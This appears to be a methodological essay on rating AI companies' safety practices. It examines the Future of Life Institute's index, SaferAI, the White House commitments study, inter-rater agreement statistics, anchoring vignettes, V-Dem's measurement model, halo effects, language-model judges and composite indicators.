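For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. Staff preferred companies' own documents to secondary reports, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April they also emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. It included questions about financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence between the companies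 and any outside testers they had used.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous one. The institute published the answers in full, so readers can see what each company claimed. But it could not verify the claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation".

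Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain, so a company that declines does worse on that indicator as well as losing a chance to supply evidence. This is reasonable in a domain about openness, but the domain counts towards the overall grade, which readers will probably take as a grade for safety. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the edition for which it stopped answering. The panel gave more serious reasons for xAI's low marks, including gaps in its testing and reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of minors, so the missing survey is at most a small part of the explanation.

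The institute had too little evidence to rate any company on protecting its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. This matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, so the index looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments don't show whether the weights are secure, since a company could test carefully whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave the model easy to steal.

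The reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there. Other evidence about its governance may explain the higher grade, but the institute had no rule for handling missing evidence, so each reviewer had to decide how to treat it.

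Any cut-off date also creates gaps. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is dated 30 June, four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence and shortly before it published the index in July. The panel's criticisms of xAI's framework therefore concern an earlier version. Raters need a cut-off to judge all companies on the same period, but a reader looking up one company should check what it has published since.

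### The White House commitments study

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept the commitments.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, a design inspired by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, both by hand and with an AI search tool. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 if they did not or if the search found no relevant documents. Two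 researchers scored every pair separately, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with the whole team.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Of the eight commitments, security of model weights had the lowest scores. Its three indicators were keeping weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies with 0% but give 100% in their table of scores.

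The 17% comes from 8 ones and 40 zeros, and a zero means only that the search found too little public documentation. If every company had all three measures in place and most didn't disclose them, the true figure would be 100%. If the silent companies had none of them and the others described theirs truthfully, it would be 17%. The study can't show where in that range the true figure lies, so we can't conclude from the 17% that most of these companies protect their weights badly.

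Companies have good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed description of their defences would help attackers. They had also promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. But each of the three measures had been disclosed by at least one company. Anthropic indicated that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments and access controls. An attacker gains little from learning that such measures exist, so security doesn't fully explain why other companies disclosed nothing about them. The 17% is good evidence that the public cannot check how most companies protect their weights, but it is not a reliable measure of how well they protect them.

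Some of the zeros may also come from companies to which the question hardly applied. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment makes little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. For the commitment on watermarking audio and images, however, they gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models. This helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that did make such models. A separate "not applicable" mark would have made the averages for both commitments easier to interpret.

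### Safety mixed with openness

A score based on public documents partly measures how much a company publishes. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues think the practices of early signatories, most of which are members, may fit the commitments better. The forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies meet such commitments, so its members may be better at both meeting the commitments and documenting what they do.

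The resulting error can go in either direction. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate one with detailed commitments but poor follow-through. A rater can't assume that these errors cancel out, because they affect different companies.

Excluding outside sources makes the second error more likely. In the White House study, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited positive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, to keep the standard consistent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, by contrast, thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but lowered its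 mark because of how the company had treated dissent. Taking such conduct into account is better for judging practices, but it depends on journalists having investigated every company equally hard.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI's release of Grok 4 contains both problems, an undocumented practice and a commitment that the company was slow to honour. The company launched the model on the night of 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A week later it had still not published a model card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

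How clearly xAI broke its word depends on which promise is meant. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may publish" certain information and would share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" after major releases. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". Read strictly, the draft didn't commit xAI to publishing a model card and may not have covered Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues' charge that xAI failed to follow its framework is therefore somewhat stronger than the draft's wording supports. xAI made a firmer promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where, as Nolan notes, it committed to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about risk assessments.

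The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 without its safeguards scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts averaged 22%. xAI called the model's biology capabilities the area of highest concern and said it had added filters against weapons-related requests. The same day, xAI (2025) issued a final framework, in which it still described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

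The card also cites "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 is worse at hacking than a human professional, without naming the tester. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. AI Lab Watch found that xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change. xAI also removed a paragraph reporting the institute's view that Grok 4 without safeguards, like other leading models, could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. A claim of outside testing is much weaker if readers can't find out who did the tests.

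The most accurate way to score xAI in mid-July would have been to give it the lowest mark for publishing results on time and to record the quality of its testing as "not disclosed". Treating the missing card as proof that nobody had tested the model would probably have been a mistake, given what Hendrycks said. Leaving the indicator blank would have been too generous, because the public had access to a model with expert-level biology knowledge and no published account of its risks. AI Lab Watch also says that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch.

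Raters also need to update such records. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers tests related to weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI now says on its *Trust & Safety* web page that it publishes a detailed card for each frontier model. Raters should credit the newer cards in a current score and record the six-week delay as part of the company's history.

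### When silence is itself a failing

Some scorecard authors defend low marks for nondisclosure as a matter of principle. Stelling and colleagues say that they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They argue that any legal liability created by detailed commitments is the accountability that safety frameworks are meant to provide. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a regulator has little to enforce if the framework contains nothing specific.

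Wang and colleagues also argue that counting only a company's own publications is fair, because every company can raise its score by publishing more and none loses points because of an inaccurate leak. They admit that some companies may have kept commitments without leaving public evidence, but think it appropriate to judge high-profile public promises by public disclosures.

These arguments are convincing for information that outsiders need and can use safely, such as who may stop a release, which test results would stop it, and what the latest tests found. They are less convincing for the details of a company's defences against theft. For those, a scorecard could require a public statement that the main protections exist and ask for an auditor's confirmation that they work. AI Lab Watch suggested this for xAI, since an auditor can comment publicly on a company's security without revealing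 anything sensitive.

A company that stays silent about something it should have disclosed has failed at accountability, but not necessarily at safety. A scorecard's author should decide before rating begins which practices companies must make public, and state the requirement next to the relevant indicator. A rater who penalised silence afterwards, and only where a company already looked bad, would let a general impression determine the score.

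### A worked example: two undisclosed indicators

Suppose a scorecard rates a company's practices from 1 to 5 on five equally weighted indicators. The company scores 4 on three and has disclosed nothing about the other two.

| Treatment of the two undisclosed indicators | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as 1 | (4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 | 2.8 |
| Ignore them | (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 | 4.0 |
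| Assume the best possible practice | (4 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 | 4.4 |

The evidence is compatible with any average from 2.8 to 4.4. Scoring undisclosed practices as 1 gives 2.8, which treats the worst case as if the rater had observed it. Leaving them out gives 4.0, which would be right if they were on average as good as the disclosed ones. That assumption is usually optimistic, because companies have more reason to publish what makes them look good.

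Ignoring undisclosed indicators also rewards secrecy. If the company's true ratings on the last two were both 2, it would average 3.2 with full disclosure, but it gets 4.0 by withholding them. Under the harsher rule, withholding them would give it 2.8, so it would gain by disclosing even these mediocre practices.

The choice of how to score undisclosed indicators can reverse a ranking. A second company that discloses everything and scores 3 on every indicator has an average of 3.0. It ranks above the first company if undisclosed indicators count as 1, and below it if they are ignored. Since 3.0 lies inside the first company's range, the evidence doesn't show which company has better practices, and the scorecard should not rank one above the other.

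The best way to report the first company's result is to give the range and the amount of disclosure together: "2.8 to 4.4; rated 4 on three of five indicators, two not disclosed". The detailed table should show each blank as "not disclosed", never as a 1, and the calculation should leave out indicators that don't apply to the company. If the publisher needs a single number, 2.8 is defensible as long as it is labelled as the lowest score compatible with the evidence. Openness can have its own figure, here three out of five, so that readers can see it without mistaking it for safety.

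Wide ranges may frustrate readers who want a clear ranking, but raters can often narrow them by looking for stronger evidence. If a reliable news report established that the company does nothing on one of the undisclosed indicators, that indicator would get an actual score of 1, and the range would shrink to between 2.8 and 3.6.

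## Calibrating the people who rate

Two people who read the same evidence about a company can still give it different scores. Researchers can calibrate subjective ratings of governance to the extent that they can measure how much raters differ and put scores from strict and lenient raters on a common scale. But no calibration method can remove a mistake that all the raters share.

### Agreement, strictness and correctness

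Raters agree if they give the same company the same level. They are equally strict if they demand the same standard for each level, and they are correct if the level matches what the company has committed to or done. Any of these can be true without the others. A rater who always marks one level below a colleague never agrees with them, yet the two put every company in the same order. Two raters who are equally strict on average can disagree about every company if each is generous where the other is harsh. Two raters who believed xAI's claim that it could protect its models from theft would agree about its security, but both would be wrong if the claim was false.

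To check correctness, raters need a standard outside their own judgement. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of checking people's reports of voting against public records and their ratings of their own health against medical tests. AI safety has few such records, so for now scorecards can address agreement and strictness much more than correctness.

### Measuring agreement between two raters

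Suppose raters X and Y each score ten firms from 1 to 5.

| Firm | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

They give six of the ten firms the same level, so their exact agreement is 60%. Some of that could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by asking how often the raters would have matched if each had handed out the same levels at random. X gave every level to 20% of the firms, while Y gave levels 1 to 5 to 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 30%. Random matches would therefore occur 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 20% of the time, and

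kappa = (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the raters achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Plain kappa gives a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same weight as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, and the quadratic version uses the square of the gap. X and Y differ by one level on four of the ten firms, so their average squared gap is 0.4. If we paired X's scores with Y's at random, the average would be 4.0. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 4.0 = 0.90. For the same scores, linear weights, which use the gap itself, give 0.75, and plain kappa gives 0.50. A scorecard that reports "a kappa of 0.9" should therefore say which version it used.

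Both kappas compare two raters who have each scored everything. Krippendorff's alpha also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings, so it suits a panel in which some experts skip some subjects. The version for ordinal scales gives X and Y an alpha of 0.90. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested requiring at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and treating anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable to use.

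The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between firms, rather than from differences between raters or random error. For X and Y, it is 0.91 if we count unequal strictness as an error and 0.94 if we ignore it. Both figures describe the reliability of one rater's scores. For a scorecard that publishes panel averages, the relevant version is ICC(2,k), which describes the reliability of the average of *k* raters. It is higher, at 0.95, because some of the raters' errors cancel.

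| Measure | Result for X and Y | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | How much of the agreement is luck, and how large the disagreements are |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | Every disagreement is by a single level |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 | The raters differ on four firms out of ten, and Y is always the more generous |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.90 | The same, and in a larger panel, which rater is out of line |
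| Intraclass correlation (one rater) | 0.91 | How much the result depends on having very different firms in the sample |
| Average difference | Y is 0.4 higher | Where the leniency occurs; opposite errors would cancel out |

The average difference understates Y's leniency, because Y couldn't rate firms I and J higher than the 5 X gave them. For the eight firms that X rated below 5, Y's ratings are 0.5 points higher on average. The other measures barely reflect this leniency. For example, if two of the four disagreements had gone the other way, exact agreement would still be 60%, but Y would no longer be more lenient on average. So a scorecard needs at least one measure of agreement and one of strictness. We can't tell from these numbers whether X or Y is right.

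High agreement is also easier to get when the firms differ a lot. On firms A to D alone, quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although the raters are still never more than one level apart. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) contains a real example, in which sixteen experts rated business advice from 1 to 5 and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158. Nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. AI safety scores bunch at the bottom. SaferAI gave all twelve companies between 0% and 10% for looking for unknown risks, so a correlation between raters on that item would be a poor measure of how well they understood it.

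Bunching, by contrast, inflates exact agreement. Two raters who each fail 90% of companies, choosing them at random, will agree 82% of the time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), two AI models compared research plans, and their preferences matched those of a majority of human experts in 75.3% and 73.9% of cases. Those percentages are close, but the models' kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. The study of White House commitments described earlier reported 75.6% agreement between researchers on yes-or-no items. If both researchers said yes about as often as the final average of 53%, their kappa was roughly 0.5. That is respectable for hard judgements about corporate documents, but less reassuring than the raw agreement rate suggests.

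### Anchoring vignettes

Measuring a difference in strictness doesn't correct it. Y's higher scores could mean that Y is lenient, or that Y noticed good practices that X missed. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They asked people to rate both themselves and several invented people, who were described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so when two people rate an invented person differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

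The same method works for rating firms:

1. The scorecard's author writes short descriptions of invented firms at different levels. For independent testing, Alder might let one outside team test for one risk, Birch might have outsiders test for every severe risk, and Cedar might also let them publish what they find.
2. Each rater scores the invented firms and the real firm on the same scale, with the invented firms in random order.
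3. The author replaces each rater's score for the real firm with its position among that rater's scores for the invented ones. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from 1 (below Alder) through 4 (level with Birch) to 7 (above Cedar).

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Real firm | Position of real firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4, level with Birch |
| Rater Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4, level with Birch |

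X and Y each gave the real firm the same score as Birch, so they agree about the firm. X's raw score for it is higher only because Y is stricter and scored everything one level lower.

The correction can be large. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico in 2002 how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. One vignette described a man who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares about his lack of clean water, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the correction, the Mexicans' ratings were higher than those of the Chinese.

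One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that each person uses the levels in the same way for the vignettes and for the real case. A rater would violate it by judging a real AI company more harshly because of its reputation. Missing information is probably a bigger danger, because the vignette states all the facts about Birch, while a real firm's record has many gaps, which some raters forgive and others punish. Vignettes for AI safety should therefore leave some facts undisclosed too.

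The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each description in the same way, apart from random error, and as a point on one scale. It would fail if one rater cared whether Cedar's testers were independent and another cared how much time they had. It can also fail for reasons the vignette writers never considered. King and colleagues thought of using the ability to run 20 kilometres as a sign of good health, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill.

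Researchers can test these assumptions in part. If respondents put the vignettes in an unexpected order, especially if one group does so more than another, the descriptions probably mean different things to different people. In the China–Mexico survey, the estimated order matched the expected one. Researchers can also find misreadings before the survey begins by interviewing people and asking them to explain their answers.

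A stronger test compares the corrected answers with an outside measurement. King and colleagues did this for eyesight in China and Slovakia, where some respondents also took a standard eye chart test. The Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision on the test, but they rated their own sight almost the same as the Slovaks did. After the vignette correction, the Chinese ratings were clearly worse, as on the eye chart. This is good evidence that the method can correct for strictness, although eyesight is much easier to define than risk management and can be checked with an eye chart.

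Vignettes lose information when a rater gives several of them the same score. If Y rated Alder, Birch and the real firm all 1, we would know only that the firm was between Alder and Birch, or level with one of them. Such ties are likely on a safety scale where strict raters put most things at the bottom. King and colleagues found that two or three vignettes give much of the benefit if they are close to the real cases, so most of the invented firms should be weak.

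### How V-Dem estimates strictness

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has used this approach on a much larger scale. Around five experts rate each country in each year from 0 to 4 on questions such as whether its citizens are free from political killings. "Mostly respected" and "somewhat respected" mean different things to different experts, so V-Dem doesn't simply average their answers. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinal item response model that V-Dem uses instead. Such models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

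The model has three parts. Each country has a true level *z* on a continuous scale, which nobody observes. Each expert perceives that level with some random error, whose typical size σ is small for a reliable expert. And each expert has personal thresholds τ, the cut-off points at which they move from one rating to the next. The probability that an expert gives rating *k* is

P(rating = *k*) = *F*((τ<sub>*k*</sub> − *z*) ÷ σ) − *F*((τ<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *z*) ÷ σ)

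where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, such as the normal curve. In words, it is the chance that the expert's perception falls between the thresholds on either side of *k*.

For example, two raters with a typical error of 0.5 might score a firm whose true level is 0.5. The strict rater's threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0.8, and the lenient rater's is 0.2. If their errors are normally distributed, the strict rater has a 27% chance of giving the firm a 3 or more, and the lenient rater has a 73% chance. If they give it a 2 and a 3, their thresholds can account for the difference in the model, so the scores need not mean that they disagree about the firm.

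Estimating the thresholds requires cases that several experts have rated. If one expert scores shared cases lower than the others do, the model treats that expert as strict. V-Dem has plenty of overlap within countries, because the same experts rate most of a country's history, but few experts know several countries well. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period (bridge coding) and others to rate several more countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also included vignettes, which every expert can rate without knowing any particular country. In 2018, it replaced the roughly 20% of vignettes that experts had ordered least consistently.

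Where few ratings overlap, the model has to rely on assumptions. An earlier version started by assuming that every country was about average. Experts had given several northern European countries perfect scores for decades, but few ratings linked those countries to the rest of the world, so the model's estimates for them sometimes drifted towards the middle. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average rating and moves away from it only if the data show that some experts rate more strictly than others. Pemstein and colleagues concede that the model can't find or correct such differences where there are too few links.

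The model's results look more sensible than simple averages. For political killings in the Netherlands, the averages had such wide margins of error that the range for the Nazi occupation overlapped with those for all other periods, while the model clearly separated the occupation from the rest. But this checks the model against common knowledge, and no similarly obvious case exists for AI companies.

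The model also gives more influence to reliable experts, with reliability measured by how far an expert agrees with the others (V-Dem, 2018). This usually makes sense, because careless raters tend to disagree with everyone. But an expert who alone understood a new danger would also disagree with the others, and would lose influence as a result. This is a serious drawback in AI safety, where specialists disagree about basic questions.

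### What ten firms and seven raters allow

Unlike V-Dem, a scorecard of AI companies doesn't need bridge coders, because it covers only about ten firms and every rater can score all of them. If they all do, a rater who is equally strict with every firm lowers each firm's average by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between firms unchanged. Strictness distorts comparisons mainly when different people rate different firms, subjects or editions.

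The small number of firms is also the main difficulty. Ten firms and seven raters produce 70 scores per indicator. On a five-point scale, V-Dem's full model would estimate four thresholds and a reliability for each rater, plus a level for each firm, for a total of 45 numbers. With so few scores, the estimates would mostly reflect the starting assumptions. A simpler model could give all raters the same four thresholds and let each rater shift them all up or down by a single amount. That requires 21 numbers, and a rater's scores on many indicators can help estimate that rater's shift.

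It would also help to have all seven raters score vignettes describing six invented firms. This would add 42 scores, and whoever writes the vignettes would know in advance which order to expect. At least one invented firm should be much better than any real one. No company got more than a B+ in any domain of the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, so the real grades give almost no information about what each expert would require for an A.

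Repeated ratings add less evidence than they seem to. When none of a country's experts changes a rating over a stretch of years, V-Dem treats those years as a single observation, because an expert who repeats a score has probably not judged the case afresh. Similarly, if a panel fails a company in four editions for the same missing policy, the four grades are closer to one judgement than to four.

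Even this modest calibration requires each rater's original scores, recorded before the raters discuss them. Neither of the main scorecards publishes these.

### How the two main scorecards are graded

The Future of Life Institute relies on the judgement of seven independent expert reviewers, including professors of machine learning and specialists in governance. Each reviewer grades companies only in the domains that match their expertise. The institute gives them the same evidence and descriptions of what each grade requires, and tells them to judge companies against these standards rather than rank them against each other. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain but keeps the individual grades confidential.

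The reviewers also decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently if one gives the most weight to whistleblowing and the other to who controls the board. Vignettes could reveal this disagreement, but correcting for strictness would not resolve it, because the reviewers would be using different definitions of good governance. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

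Different experts grade different domains, so comparisons between domains are uncertain. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain. This may well be true, given how little the companies have published about controlling systems smarter than people, but stricter reviewers in that domain would produce the same pattern. Changes in the panel can also shift scores, and Robert Trager, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined for this edition. If all seven reviewers graded everything and the institute replaced one of them with someone a third of a letter stricter, every company's score would fall by about 0.04, twice the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+.

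Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it hides how much they disagree. An average of C can come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The institute could show this disagreement without naming anyone by publishing the range of grades and Krippendorff's alpha for each domain.

SaferAI relies more on detailed criteria and review. As Stelling and colleagues describe, one researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment for all the companies, and another scored governance. Having one person score all the companies on a criterion is a sensible way to keep strictness constant. Two more researchers then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores "until disagreements were minimal". When a company updated its framework during the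 assessment, the team rescored it and checked the other companies again.

But little disagreement at the end of such a process doesn't show that the scores are reliable. The reviewers had seen the first scores, which may have influenced them, and the team kept working until they agreed. Another team might have settled on different scores. SaferAI's account of its method gives no reliability statistic. Two people could produce one by separately scoring a random sample of 100 of the 780 company-criterion pairs and recording their scores before comparing them. The published reasons let outsiders do this, which is an advantage over the institute's confidential grades.

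### The halo effect

A rater's good or bad impression of a company can influence their scores for everything it does, which psychologists call the halo effect. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, suspect that it affected a comparison of ten AI platforms at a global bank. A panel watched vendors demonstrate their products and scored them from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including memory, planning, ease of use and how well the platform explains its decisions.

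The nine scores rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items varies together, was 0.98. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it doesn't measure agreement between raters. Eight of the nine qualities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score, while ease of use had a correlation of 0.66. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine", largely how impressive the demonstration was.

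A halo effect is a plausible explanation, though the figures make it look a little stronger than it is. Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, and nine qualities with an average correlation of about 0.85 are enough to give an alpha of 0.98. Each quality was also compared with a total that includes it. And a vendor with better engineers might really be better at most things.

The panel's individual scores could have helped settle this. If raters who scored a platform's memory higher than their colleagues did also scored its planning and explanations higher, that would point to a halo effect, since they were all judging the same product. But the bank had not kept individual scores, so Ali and colleagues could not test for this or calculate agreement between raters, though they say that such a study should report ICC(2,k) or Krippendorff's alpha. They had to infer the size of each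 panel from the decimals in its average. A score of 7.44, for example, fits nine raters whose scores add up to 67. They estimate that between about three and ten people rated each platform, so some vendors may have had a more lenient panel.

Safety scorecards can show the same effect, because raters know which company they are judging and most already have an opinion of it. SaferAI's scores show less sign of a halo than the bank's. Across its twelve companies, the correlations between its four dimensions range from 0.37 to 0.91. The highest is between risk identification and risk analysis. This may be because the same researcher did the first scoring of both, but the two subjects are also closely related. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C− for current harms and an F for risk assessment, so the reviewers didn't grade all six domains on a single overall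 impression.

Ali and colleagues recommend asking for separate evidence for each quality, and scoring the qualities in separate sessions or in specialist groups. Raters for a safety scorecard could also score one indicator for all companies before moving to the next, and read policy excerpts with the company names removed. They would still recognise some of the companies, but removing the names would help with the less familiar ones.

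### Language models as raters

Language models can read long policies quickly and score them again whenever a company changes them, but the most relevant test so far gives reason for caution. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), models and three people scored how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on subjects such as red teaming and governance, on a scale up to 5. The models' scores differed from the human ones by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on average, and a two-point error could turn a 2 into a 4.

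The paper describes agreement among the human raters as high, but for one pair of documents they scored the match on human capital and education 3, 5 and 3. The paper also suggests that the models did badly because they had no detailed scoring rules or examples to follow. *PolicyLLM* (2026) supports this explanation. An AI judge and doctoral candidates in public policy used the same point-by-point rules, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 and differed by 0.42 points on average. But they were grading answers to policy questions, which is easier than deciding what a vague corporate promise commits a company to.

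In other tests, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project for organising evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, reports this for two models that graded chatbot answers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 answers. If models refuse to judge the most dangerous material, the missing scores would not be random, which could be a problem for safety ratings.

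*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement for work that people had produced with AI, but its method favours the model. It compares the average correlation between individual human raters with the correlation between the model and the human consensus. A consensus contains less random error than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. A fairer test would correlate each person's scores with the consensus of the other raters.

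Models can also be systematically strict or lenient. In the same study, the AI judge scored more leniently than the human raters, giving work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 against their 3.52, and work produced with Claude models 3.56 against their 3.40. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the AI judges were stricter than the human experts. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) tested a judge on a local government chatbot and found no consistent difference on most qualities, but when rating conciseness, the judge avoided the lowest level and favoured the middle. A rater with that tendency would be a poor choice for a field in which many companies deserve the lowest level.

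A language model therefore needs calibration as much as a person does. It can score the same vignettes, and the author can recheck its strictness whenever the model changes. Until a model has passed this test on real safety frameworks, it is safer to have it find relevant passages and leave the scoring to people.

### Raters' interests

Raters may also have reasons to favour or dislike a company. The clearest case is G42. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the company's framework. G42 ranked third, mainly because it scored 38% for governance, where the median was 20%. It scored only one to three points above the median on the other three dimensions, and would have ranked fifth without governance. SaferAI's advisers may have passed on governance practices that are easy to borrow from other industries, or its raters may have rewarded ideas they recognised.

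The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That rules out the most obvious problems, such as owning shares in a rated company, but people can also have a stake in a policy or a cause. One reviewer founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators covers how companies engage with such regulation. Another indicator credits companies that endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Reviewers who support these causes may be right about them and may grade fairly, but they should be held to the same standard of disclosure as SaferAI. The bank in Ali and colleagues' study had a different kind of tie, because its staff helped the vendors prepare the demonstrations that its panel then scored.

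AI judges raise the same issue, because companies on the scorecards make many of the leading models. Publishers who used an OpenAI model to rate OpenAI and its competitors would have to show that the model did not favour OpenAI, for instance by having it rate the same policy under different company names.

Few people know this field well, and many of them have advised, worked for or criticised the companies in it, so excluding everyone with a tie is impractical. Scorecards could publish the same information about their own raters that the institute already requests about companies' outside testers. If a rater has advised a company, someone else should score that company before seeing the adviser's score, and the scorecard should publish both scores.

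## Combining ratings into one score

A scorecard's author can publish only the levels for each indicator or combine them into one number. The standard guide to combining them is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It covers ten steps, from defining a concept to presenting the result. The middle steps are putting the ratings on a common scale, weighting them, combining them and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

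The OECD describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators. "Aggregators" value a single figure because it attracts journalists and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The OECD takes neither side but asks authors to explain every choice. In AI safety scorecards, several of these choices can change which company comes first.

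### Averaging levels

Most scorecards take some kind of average, which treats the distances between levels as known. But the numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the levels, and a scorecard's author could equally have chosen 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Suppose firm C has a 5 for outside testing and a 2 for monitoring, while firm D has a 4 for both. D leads by 4.0 to 3.5. On the alternative scale, the same ratings become 9 and 2 for C and 5 and 5 for D, so C leads by 5.5 to 5.0.

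The OECD explains that labels on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that keeps their order. A claim therefore has no clear meaning if it is true under some labels and false under others. The claim that D has a higher average than C has this problem, because relabelling can change which average is higher. The claim that D's lowest rating is higher than C's stays true under every allowed relabelling.

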